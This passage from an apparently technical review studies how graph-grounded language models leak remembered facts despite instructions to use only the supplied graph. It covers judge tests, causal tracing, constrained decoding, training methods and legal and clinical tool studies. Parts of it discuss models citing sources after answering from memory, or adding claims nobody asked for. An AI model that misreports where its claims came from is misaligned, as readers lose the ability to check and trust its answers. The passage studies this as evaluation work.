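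None of these figures shows how many errors come from a judge's own knowledge. A tester can measure this by adding unsupported claims to otherwise grounded replies, half well-known truths and half plausible falsehoods. Suppose the judge accepts 30 of 100 true claims, such as the one about the liver, and 8 of 100 false ones, such as a claim that too much paracetamol damages hearing. Carelessness should affect both kinds about equally, so most of the 22-point gap probably comes from the judge's knowledge.

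Replacing names with codes before judging is a useful second check. If the judge accepts "too much paracetamol can damage the liver" but rejects "too much D17 can damage the liver" against the same renamed graph, it accepted the first claim because it recognised the drug. Codes should also reduce the opposite error, in which a judge rejects a claim that the graph supports. GPT-4o made this error with the dangerous toothache advice in the study by Sun and colleagues.

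The extraction step in LLM-KAT has a related problem. Sheikhi and colleagues gave the extracting model 20,000 texts that didn't answer the question asked, such as "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" when the question was who wrote *Game of Thrones*. The model should have said that the text didn't answer the question, but it supplied an answer in 21 per cent of cases. With a text like this one, it may have remembered the author or copied the only name it saw. An older method based on a smaller model always supplied an answer.

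### Citations added after the answer

Even a perfect judge can't tell where a claim came from, because a model can write it from memory and then find a triple to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and as faithful only if the source also helped cause the model to write it.

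Some systems search for sources only after the model has written its answer, so their citations can't be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested a system more likely to cite faithfully, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five passages each and recorded which phrases it cited. They then added a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", without context to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so the model had no good reason to cite that passage for it.

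The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57 per cent when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. In many of these cases, the model seems to have matched words without checking the passage's content.

Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57 per cent of citations are post-rationalised. The figure is the share of deliberately altered passages that the model cited, so it is weak evidence about the model's ordinary citations. A bad citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the fact in the original passage and then cited the wrong one. The study also tested only one model, which is now old.

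A more direct test is to delete the cited triple and ask again. Suppose the model cites the co-codamol triple for its claim that co-codamol contains paracetamol. If the claim stays after the deletion, the model can produce it from memory, but it may still have used the triple the first time. Altering the triple as well helps to tell these cases apart:

| After deleting the triple | After changing "paracetamol" to "aspirin" | Likely explanation |
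|---|---|---|
| The claim disappears | The reply names aspirin | The model relied on the triple |
| The claim stays | The reply names aspirin | The model uses the triple if there is one, and memory otherwise |
| The claim stays | The reply still names paracetamol | The claim came from memory, and the citation was added to it |

Wallat and colleagues propose altering the cited source in this way but did not run the test. Anyone who runs it should try each version of the source several times, including the unaltered one, because a free-text reply may omit a claim by chance.

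### Memory or invention

A claim that isn't in the graph breaks the instruction wherever it came from, but it is leakage only if the model learned it in training. The model could also have made it up. Suppose another reply includes "The ward pharmacist reviews paracetamol charts on Mondays." This isn't in the graph, and it couldn't have been in any training text because the ward is invented.

Closed-book sampling helps to show whether the model remembered a claim that is absent from the graph or invented it. The tester turns each absent claim into an open question, such as "What harm can too much paracetamol do?", and asks it perhaps 20 times without the graph. The sampling has to allow some randomness, or the model will give nearly the same reply every time. If 19 replies mention the liver, the model almost certainly holds that fact in memory. If the replies vary widely, the model more likely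 invented the original claim.

A question that tests whether a model knows a claim should not contain the claim. A model may answer yes to "Can too much paracetamol damage the liver?" without having known the answer. It may also give the same answer every time without knowing the fact. For example, a model asked when a ward pharmacist reviews charts might always say Monday because that is the obvious guess. The tester should therefore also consider whether the fact could have been in the training data.

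Neither LLM-KAT nor FACTS Grounding includes this step, so the failures they report mix remembered facts with invented ones. The difference matters to developers because a model that adds true facts about the liver may stop if the prompt bans outside knowledge more clearly, but one that invents ward routines would be unreliable even if outside knowledge were allowed.

### Evidence from inside the model

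All of these methods infer a claim's source from the text of the reply. With an open model, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2 7B and the smaller Phi-2 in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They used 1,209 sentences for the models to complete, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and had GPT-4 write a short context for each sentence that contained the answer exactly once.

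One of their methods is causal tracing. The researchers run the model normally, then run it again with the subject ("The Space Needle") scrambled, which makes the right answer less likely. They then restore one activation at a time from the normal run and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

indirect effect = P(answer with one activation restored) − P(answer with the subject scrambled)

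A large effect at the subject suggests that the model is retrieving stored information about the Space Needle. In Llama-2, the average effect at the subject's last token was 0.2 without any context and 0.0375 with the context, about a fifth as large. These averages cover 50 of the sentences and the layers where earlier research had located stored facts.

Wadhwa and colleagues also blocked parts of the models' attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. Blocking the path from the subject in the question to the point where the answer appears reduced the answer's probability by less than 5 per cent. Blocking the path from the answer in the context reduced it by 20 per cent in Llama-2 and 25 per cent in Phi-2. They conclude that the models took a shortcut, relying mainly on the context and very little on memory.

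The blocking result supports this fairly well, but the tracing result is weaker evidence. The researchers scrambled only the subject when there was no context, but both the subject and the whole context when there was one. Restoring one activation may have less effect when more of the prompt is damaged. The paper also overstates a third measure, how much attention the answer draws. According to a caption, the answer word in the context gets five times as much attention as the subject, but the averages in the text are about 1.3 times for Llama-2 and twice for Phi-2.

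These results don't conflict with the leakage found on altered graphs. In this experiment, the context always contained the answer and never contradicted the model's memory, so copying the answer was always easiest. The researchers also measured only the next word or so, whereas the sentence about the liver comes after the model has given the graph's answer. An average over many prompts can also be low even if the answer comes from memory in one case out of ten.

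For a leakage test, it would be more useful to detect memory in individual claims. In principle, a tester could do this with the blocking method, by cutting off attention to the graph while the model writes a claim and checking whether the claim becomes less likely. If "3 g" becomes unlikely but "damage the liver" doesn't, the second claim probably didn't depend on the graph. Such a detector would need testing on claims whose source is known, for example from altered graphs and invented entities. Wallat and colleagues also call for examining internal states, to check an assumption behind their citation test.

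It's unclear how much of this applies to current systems. Wadhwa and colleagues left instruction-trained models for later work, so their experiment can't show what a no-outside-knowledge instruction changes inside a model. Many current models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to use remembered facts. Outside testers can't inspect or block activations in commercial models such as GPT-5, so they can only change the graph and compare the replies.

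## Restricting the model by means other than an instruction

Besides instructing the model, developers can change the software around it or train it further. Graph-Constrained Reasoning and database queries can guarantee that one part of the output comes from the graph. Context-aware decoding and extra training make an answer from the graph more likely but don't guarantee it.

### Letting the model write only real paths

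In Graph-Constrained Reasoning, one of the methods Dell'Oro tested, a small model writes paths through the graph and a larger, general-purpose model uses them to answer the question. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how the software stops the small model from inventing a path.

Suppose the ward adds (co-codamol, contains, codeine) to its graph, and a nurse asks, "Do any ingredients of co-codamol have a daily limit?" The software finds the entity in the question, co-codamol, and matches it to the graph. It then collects every path of one or two triples that starts there. Finally, it stores the paths in a prefix tree, where paths that begin the same way share a branch. This graph has three:

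```
co-codamol
└── contains
    ├── codeine                              (path 1 ends)
    └── paracetamol                          (path 2 ends)
        └── maximum daily dose on this ward
            └── 3 g                          (path 3 ends)
```

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one of the likelier tokens. Here the software steps in before the pick:

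adjusted probability ∝ model's probability × C

C is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 if it doesn't. After "co-codamol → contains", the small model can only begin "codeine" or "paracetamol". If it gave "aspirin" a probability of 20 per cent, that drops to zero. After "maximum daily dose on this ward", the tree has a single branch, so the model has to write "3 g" even if it learned 4 g in training.

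When the path is complete, the software lifts the restriction and the small model adds a provisional answer. The general model then receives ten paths with their provisional answers and writes the final answer.

The software blocks every token that would leave the tree, so any finished path must exist in the graph. Luo and colleagues report that, as expected, this held for 100 per cent of the correctly answered questions. When they ran the system without the tree on ComplexWebQuestions, it got about as many answers right, but only 48.1 per cent of those answers came with a path that existed in the graph. A correct answer with a plausible path is therefore poor evidence that the answer came from the graph.

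### Why the final answer can still ignore the path

The general model writes without restriction, so it can receive the path ending in 3 g and still answer 4 g. An answer can also contradict a path the model wrote itself. In one example from the run without the tree, the model was asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". With the tree, the path also ended in Mobile, but the answer may still have come from memory. Altered graphs can help show whether an answer came from the graph or from memory, and Dell'Oro's showed that some still came from memory.

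Memory can also influence which paths the small model picks, because the tree only determines which ones are possible. A path that exists in the graph may also fail to answer the question. When asked which electorate the politician Anna Bligh represented, the system found a path to Queensland, where she held office, and gave that answer instead of South Brisbane. When asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, it found a path from him to his son and then to the son's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer was right, but two people can have a child without being married, so under a strict no-outside-knowledge instruction the model should have reported only that she is the child's other parent.

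The tree has no branch for "no path answers this", so when the graph lacks the answer, the small model still has to write paths, and the general model gets ten that don't help. In one such case, the graph didn't record who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". Luo and colleagues describe their method as having "zero hallucination", but they define this to mean that every path is in the graph, which is a much narrower claim than most readers would take from the phrase.

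Removing the general model isn't a good fix. When Luo and colleagues used the small model's provisional answers directly, precision fell from 80.0 to 58.0 per cent on WebQSP and from 61.1 to 32.8 per cent on ComplexWebQuestions. Those answers are also unrestricted, so the small model could still draw on its memory to produce them.

A developer could instead restrict the final answer to entities at the ends of the paths. The system could then answer 4 g only if a path led to it. But it could still choose the wrong entity, as Llama-4-Scout often did in *KG-Guard* when the answer was missing. Another option is to give the general model codes in place of names, so that it can recall less outside knowledge, and have the software restore the names afterwards.

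### Showing the result of a database query

A more drastic solution is to keep the model away from the answer. The model turns the nurse's question into a database query, the database runs it, and the software displays the result without asking a model to rewrite it. In Cypher, the query language of Neo4j, the query for the paracetamol limit might be:

```
MATCH (d {name: "paracetamol"})-[:MAX_DAILY_DOSE]->(limit)
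RETURN d.name, limit.value
```

The nurse sees "paracetamol, maximum daily dose on this ward: 3 g". The model never receives the 3 g figure, so it can't correct it to 4 g. In the Neo4j and LangChain set-ups described earlier, a model turns the query result into a sentence and could change the result as it does so.

The guarantee that the displayed value is in the graph has a loophole, because `RETURN "4 g"` is a valid query that doesn't look anything up. The software should therefore reject any query that returns a value written into the query itself.

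Memory can also enter through the search conditions. Suppose a nurse asks which beta blockers the ward stocks, and the graph lists the stocked drugs but not their classes. A model might write a query for bisoprolol, atenolol and propranolol by name. Every drug in the result would be in the graph, but the model would have used its training to classify them as beta blockers. Testing with coded names would expose this, because the model couldn't use its training to choose which codes to list.

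The more common problem is likely to be a query that asks for the wrong thing:

| Mistake in the query | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| It asks for the maximum single dose | 1 g, which is in the graph but isn't the daily limit |
| It searches for ibuprofen | 1.2 g, which is another drug's limit |
| It searches for "Panadol", which isn't in the graph | No result |
| It follows the relation in the wrong direction | No result |

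An empty result may mean that the graph lacks the information or that the query is faulty. The software can prompt the model to correct a query that fails, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's system did, but a query that runs and returns the wrong drug's limit produces no error to trigger a correction. The display should therefore include the drug and the relation as well as the number.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru showed with their pre-written queries that the lookup itself needn't be a source of error. If most of the ward's questions are of a few kinds, its staff could write those queries in advance and leave the model to choose one and fill in the name. The model could still choose the wrong query, but it would have far fewer ways to go wrong. However, such a system can only look things up, so it can't explain a limit or give advice that needs a paragraph.

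### Subtracting what the model remembers

Context-aware decoding leaves the model free to write any answer but changes the probabilities of its tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without it, and favour tokens that the text makes more likely:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with text − α × score without text

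The scores are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the model writes as usual. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes:

adjusted probability ∝ P(with text)^(1 + α) / P(without text)^α

Suppose the ward's graph gives the 3 g limit, and the model is about to write the number. For simplicity, it considers only three tokens:

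| Next token | With graph | Without graph | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 70% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 85% | 24% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

At α = 1, the weight for "3" is 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.2, and the weights for "4" and "1" are 0.29 and 0.1. Dividing 3.2 by the total gives "3" a probability of 89 per cent. The correction changes the model's most likely output from "4" to "3".

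The method helps much less when the graph doesn't contain the answer. If the graph doesn't change the probabilities at all, the two terms in the formula cancel and the memory answer remains the most probable. A partly relevant graph can be worse. Suppose the graph contains ibuprofen's limit of 1.2 g but none for paracetamol, and this raises the probability of "1" from 3 to 15 per cent, while "4" falls from 85 to 80 and "3" from 12 to 5. At α = 1, the probability of "1", a wrong guess, rises to 49 per cent, about the same as that of "4", the memory answer. The method makes the model more likely to abstain only if adding the graph already does.

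Shi and colleagues tested the method on the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues. LLaMA-30B, which had no instruction training, gave the substitute answer 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 per cent with the method, so most of its answers were still wrong. FLAN-T5 11B, which had instruction training and is therefore more like a current chat model, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent, and its score on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5 having trained on the same set of questions. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to avoid side effects of this kind.

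Another test suggests that the correction could also strengthen the instruction. Shi and colleagues asked models to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early". Using the correction to favour this request raised LLaMA-30B's success rate from 25.8 to 50.6 per cent. A developer could likewise include the no-outside-knowledge instruction only in the run with the graph, so that the correction amplifies the effect of both the graph and the instruction.

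Context-aware decoding needs little extra computing when the graph is long, because only the question and answer go through the model twice. By the formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), a 1,000-token graph with a 20-token question and a 50-token answer needs about 7 per cent more computing. The bigger obstacle is that the method needs the model's score for every possible token, which commercial services generally don't provide.

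### Training the model to prefer the supplied facts

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) change the model's weights instead. They first built ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions based on Wikidata triples about popular subjects that models are likely to have learned about. One question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. The true path goes through the United Kingdom to Charles III. In the altered version, Moore is a citizen of the United States and its president is Željko Komšić.

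The model receives these triples in short descriptions rather than directly. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each original fact, and the researchers then replaced the names in the text. A third of the questions need one fact, which the researchers changed. Another third need a chain of two to four facts, of which they changed one, and the last third need such a chain with every fact changed.

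Each training example pairs two replies to the same question. The "faithful" reply follows the altered facts to Komšić, and the "stubborn" one follows the true facts to Charles III. Direct preference optimisation, the DPO in the method's name, trains the model to favour the first over the second by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(F_new / F_old) − log(S_new / S_old)])

F and S are the probabilities of the faithful and stubborn replies under the original model (old) and the model in training (new). σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. The loss falls when the faithful reply gains more probability than the stubborn one.

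The researchers compared this with a prompt that combined an instruction with a question about what the passage's narrator thinks. For questions that need one fact, the table gives the percentage of replies with the altered answer, then the percentage with the original one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Special prompt | After Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 / 25.6 | 77.3 / 13.3 | 92.3 / 3.3 |
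| Llama3-8B | 35.8 / 44.3 | 32.7 / 30.3 | 69.7 / 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 40.5 | 60.3 / 20.0 | 78.6 / 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 43.3 | 58.0 / 20.3 | 74.3 / 11.6 |

Training worked better than the prompt for every model. It also helped on the altered Natural Questions passages, where the memorization ratio fell from 45–53 per cent to 1–12 per cent. But when every fact in the chain was altered, the trained models gave the altered answer only 47 to 55 per cent of the time. The paper's headline improvement of 280 per cent for Qwen2-7B is an average of relative gains, and much of it comes from this hardest set, where the score rose from 10.0 to 54.9.

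The training doesn't erase anything. On TruthfulQA, a test of general factual accuracy without supplied text, scores moved by about 2 points at most. This is good for a model with other uses, but the model can still draw on the 4 g limit when the ward's graph doesn't give one. The training pairs don't prepare the model for that situation, because the text always contains an answer and neither reply abstains. A model could learn from them to name whatever is in the text, as the small models trained by Yamin and colleagues did. An obvious remedy would be to add graphs that lack the answer, with abstention as the preferred reply. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have done little testing on ordinary retrieval, where most passages don't contradict the model.

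### Do the gains survive outside constructed tests?

Each of these methods looks good in its proposers' own experiments. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on the same questions, using nine models. The supplied text either agreed with the correct answer or the model's memory, conflicted with it, or was irrelevant.

The questions came from three sources. CounterFact has one-sentence facts made from triples, NQ has Wikipedia passages with substituted answers for the conflicts, and DRUID has real claims with evidence from the web.

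When the text is irrelevant, CUB counts the memory answer as correct. A leakage test would count the same answer as a failure, so a technique that scores well on CUB's irrelevant text may be the wrong choice for a ward that wants the model to abstain. In the table of results for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the two conflict columns show how often the model gave the text's answer, and the last column shows how often it gave its memory answer.

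| Technique | What it does | CounterFact, conflict | NQ, conflict | NQ, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.9% | 65.0% | 31.0% |
| Prompting | Uses the best of 12 prompts | 98.6% | 66.7% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to use relevant text and ignore the rest | 62.3% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| Multi-agent | Has the model check the text's relevance and its own answer | 11.6% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
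| PH3 +context | Switches off parts of the model that supply memory | 84.0% | 64.4% | 26.9% |
| PH3 +memory | Switches off parts that supply context | 27.6% | 66.1% | 30.9% |
| COIECD | Adjusts decoding when it detects a conflict | 9.1% | 60.1% | 40.8% |
| ACD | Adjusts decoding to resist irrelevant text | 11.5% | 62.1% | 44.6% |

On CounterFact, a better prompt nearly quadrupled the share of answers taken from the text, and switching off memory more than tripled it. Neither made much difference on NQ. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the CounterFact gains are inflated because the default prompt there was only a sentence to complete, with no instruction or examples. Some techniques may therefore have made up for a bad prompt, and would add little to a good one.

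Results on the real evidence in DRUID were no more encouraging. Many of its conflicting cases contain insufficient evidence, so the right response is to decline to judge the claim. Switching off context raised Qwen's score on the conflicting cases from 57.1 to 81.4 per cent, but cut it from 87.8 to 3.1 per cent when the evidence was relevant and didn't conflict, apparently because the model had started declining to judge almost every claim. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect, cutting the score on conflicting cases to 13.2 per cent and raising the other score to 96.4 per cent.

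On average across models and types of text, the techniques barely changed the results on NQ and DRUID. The 2026 conference version of *CUB*, which covers 11 models, likewise reports that most techniques can't handle the full range of text and that simple constructed datasets inflate their performance.

CUB doesn't include Graph-Constrained Reasoning, Context-DPO or the original form of context-aware decoding, and it doesn't supply whole graphs. Its closest match to a supplied triple is the single facts in CounterFact, but the gains there are the least trustworthy. A developer who wants to use one of these techniques should test a well-worded instruction with and without it, using altered versions of the system's own graphs and versions that lack the answer.

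The multi-agent results point to a particular risk for systems that check relevance before answering. On conflicting CounterFact facts, models often judged the text irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned in training, despite instructions to ignore that knowledge. In the ward's system, such a check could discard the 3 g limit before it reached the answering model.

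## What the findings mean for high-stakes advice

A hospital or law firm that installs a graph-based system usually wants staff to be able to rely on an answer without looking everything up again. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. The graph is correct and contains everything needed to answer the question.
2. The search put the right part of the graph in the prompt.
3. The model used only that part, and read it correctly.

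If the triples are correct, the search finds the relevant ones, and the model answers only from them, the answer is right and a reader can check each claim against a triple. Leakage breaks the third condition. Even if a pharmacist has approved every triple and the search has found the ward's 3 g limit, the model could still give a nurse a 4 g limit from its training.

A reviewer who matches every claim to a triple doesn't need the third premise, because the check will expose anything the model added. A nurse at a bedside has no time to check each claim and depends entirely on that premise.

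### Why a true leaked claim can still do harm

Suppose the model correctly gives the 3 g limit and adds from memory that adults under 50 kg may need less. That is true in general, but this ward's limit already allows for low weight. A nurse who thinks the pharmacist wrote both sentences might reduce the dose a second time and leave a patient in pain.

A leaked claim is also hard to correct. If the pharmacist changes a triple, answers based on it change the same day, but a fact from the model's training stays the same until someone changes the model. Most leaked claims may well be true, like the hurricane links GPT-5.5 supplied without evidence, so staff would have little reason to be suspicious before a false one appears.

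### What happened with legal research tools

Commercial legal tools show how each premise can fail in practice. Some vendors had advertised retrieval as a cure for invented citations, and Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones to suit a conclusion. Between March and May 2024, they ran the questions through Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and marked the answers by hand.

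An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Lexis+ AI gave correct and properly supported answers to 65 per cent of the questions and Westlaw to 42 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only 19 per cent, mainly because more than 60 per cent of its answers were incomplete.

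The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers to which a cause contributed. One answer can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Premise that fails | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 2 | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a later case had overruled it | 1 or 2 | 38% | 23% | 34% |
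| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 3 | 28% | 61% | 49% |

None of these figures is a leakage rate. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had found but not the exact passages that reached the model, so they couldn't tell remembered claims from misreadings. They warn that a model may follow a general rule instead of the exception that applies, because it may have trained on far more text about the rule. The ward's 3 g limit is one such exception.

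They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if it cites a source that doesn't support it, because the citation gives the reader false confidence. In a related problem, Westlaw often stated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases marked as bad law. If so, readers would find it hardest to check the claims most likely to be false.

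These results are more than two years old, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. Newer tools seem to do better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested tools on 200 US legal research questions, with answers collected in July 2025. Three legal tools scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80. But the questions, scoring and products were different, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the tools have improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing from *VLAIR*. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was its customer.

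ChatGPT sometimes told the user that it couldn't find a judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge. Markers could give these answers partial credit, which is reasonable in a test of usefulness. Under an instruction to use no outside knowledge, the same answers would be leakage.

### When the graph is wrong

The first premise can also be false, and then a model that keeps to the graph repeats the error. Suppose another ward uses the general limit of 4 g, and a clerk enters it as 40 g. A model that follows the instruction answers 40 g, even though it learned the right figure in training. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) makes the same objection to retrieval systems that suppress a model's own knowledge, arguing that this leads to "blind acceptance of flawed or conflicting information".

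What a model learned in training is more useful for detecting such errors than for correcting them. If the clerk on the first ward types 30 g instead of 3 g, the model may well detect that 30 g is far too high, but the figure it learned is 4 g, which is also above the ward's limit. If the clerk types 3.5 g, the model cannot distinguish the mistake from a legitimate local rule. ClashEval, whose questions included drug dosages, likewise found that models were less likely to adopt large errors than small ones.

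In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the only retrieved text. The model answered just 15 per cent correctly, even though the only instruction was "Based on the context, answer concisely", which doesn't forbid outside knowledge. The researchers didn't also ask the questions without the text, so the model might have got some of them wrong anyway.

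They then tried a prompt that lets the model override the text. It has the model work through five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the text implies.
2. Give the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Check whether the two conflict.
4. If they do, find the statement responsible and judge it against established history or science.
5. Give the most reliable answer.

This raised the score on the misconceptions to 62 per cent. In a larger test with 2,250 questions, each with an intact and an altered passage, the results were mixed:

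| Prompt | Intact passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five steps | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The five-step prompt gains 15.1 points when the passage is wrong and loses 17.7 when it is right. If *p* is the share of passages that are wrong, it gives more correct answers overall only if

15.1 × *p* > 17.7 × (1 − *p*)

which means that more than 54 per cent of passages would have to be wrong. No hospital would use a graph that bad. But not all errors are equally harmful, and repeating 40 g could be far worse than answering 4 g where the limit is 3 g. If following a wrong passage did 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, overriding would pay once 5.5 per cent of passages were wrong.

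These figures are only a rough guide. With the five-step prompt, the model did better with altered passages than with intact ones, which is odd. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained other evidence for the true answer, and that the scoring may have credited hedged replies. Neither suggestion explains why the model would do worse with intact passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the alterations. The five-step prompt raised three Claude models' scores on altered passages by only 2 to 5 points.

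### When memory is better than the sources

Even a correct set of sources may help less than a model's own training. In *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools that use retrieval (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) with three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the main scores. On medical licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent, OpenEvidence 89.6 and UpToDate 88.4. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations, the general models scored 77 to 88 per cent and the clinical tools 61 to 63.

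*Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak's news report in a medical journal, covers the dispute that followed. Peer reviewers had objected that the general models might have trained on the answers to the public questions, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models did better again. This is better evidence, though an outside expert told Spichak that such ratings may favour models that write more fluently.

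Both companies rejected the study. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence alleged a conflict of interest, claiming it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system to build a rival product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but OpenEvidence had helped develop the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

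Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the published HealthBench score of 88 must come from an easier subset of the benchmark, which uses fewer criteria and has no penalties. When they ran GPT-5.2, it scored 90.9 on that subset but 46.5 on the full benchmark, where the benchmark's own ideal answers scored only about 47. If they are right, the ranking wouldn't change, but 88 would be less impressive than it looks.

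The comparison scored the quality of the answers, not their source, so it doesn't measure leakage. It also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, since the clinical tools may use different underlying models. But if its ranking is right, forbidding a strong model to use its memory could make its general medical advice worse. The remaining reasons for the ban would be local rules, private data and auditing. Medical training wouldn't teach a model what a particular ward decided about paracetamol, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graphs helped only with facts the models didn't already have.

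### Obey, override or flag

When a model's memory conflicts with the graph, a developer can have the model follow the graph without comment, override the graph when it looks wrong, or give the graph's answer and note the conflict separately.

| Policy | Graph correctly gives 3 g | Graph gives 30 g by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Obey silently | 3 g | 30 g |
| Override | 4 g, which is wrong for this ward | 4 g, which is above the limit but much safer than 30 g |
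| Flag | 3 g, with a note that the usual adult limit is 4 g | 30 g, with a note that the usual adult limit is 4 g |

Silent obedience is acceptable if something else catches errors in the graph, such as a database rule that rejects any paracetamol limit above 4 g. Overriding the graph is the worst choice for the ward because it fails on the local rules the graph was built to supply. It also makes auditing harder, since a reader can't tell which answers the model changed.

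Flagging keeps the graph's answer intact and makes the outside knowledge visible. It works best as two separate requests, one with the graph and the ban on outside knowledge and one with neither, with ordinary software comparing the answers. A single prompt asking for both would put the model's answer from memory into the text just before it writes the graph answer. It would also spoil the comparison because the model would have seen the graph before answering from memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness in their five steps, where the model has already read the passage when it reports its own knowledge.

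The note should give the two answers but not the model's account of how it weighed them. Chen and colleagues added to the model's reasoning a false statement that it would trust the context completely because there was no conflict. Gemini's accuracy on altered passages fell from 78.1 to 28.0 per cent, but the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed, so for some models the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer.

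False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a graph has 1,000 dose limits, of which 5 are wrong, and the model's memory conflicts with all 5 and with 10 per cent of the rest. That makes about 105 flags, of which only one in 21 marks a real error. Nurses would soon learn to ignore them, particularly a flag that appears with every question about a common drug such as paracetamol. A pharmacist could check all 105 in an afternoon, before the graph goes live, and mark the correct limits as confirmed. Nurses would then see flags only for limits that nobody has confirmed. For a gross mismatch such as 30 g, the system could withhold the figure until someone confirms it.

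### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 questions and finds no leaks. The true leakage rate could still be above zero, because a model that leaks rarely may get through 300 questions by luck. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no leaks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1.0%

If a model answers 300 questions without a leak, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its leak rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no leaks, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 questions. A single leak in 300 questions raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

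The bound covers only leaks that the check can detect. If a checker detects about half of all leaks, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with ungrounded replies in the FACTS tests, the bound doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

Long answers make the problem worse. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being leaked, and an answer has 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

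If a test finds no leaks of outside knowledge in 300 claims, the leak rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per claim. At that rate, 18 per cent of answers containing 20 claims would include a leak. Getting that figure below 1 per cent requires a rate under 0.05 per cent per claim, which takes about 6,000 claims without a leak to show. Magesh and colleagues suggest a similar effect in their legal study, where Westlaw had the highest hallucination rate and the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

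Claims in one answer are rarely independent. A model that adds one background fact may add several, so the same number of leaks will affect fewer answers than if the leaks were independent. This also makes 300 claims from 15 answers much weaker evidence than 300 claims from 300 answers. Counting whole answers is simpler, because 300 answers without a leak put the upper bound on the share of answers with a leak at 1 per cent, however the leaks cluster.

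### Why published rates don't carry over

A developer might hope to skip all this and use a published leakage rate. But a rate from altered graphs applies only to questions where graph and memory disagree, and real questions include many others. A better estimate for short answers is

share of answers with a visible leak = *c* × *L*₁ + *s* × *L*₂

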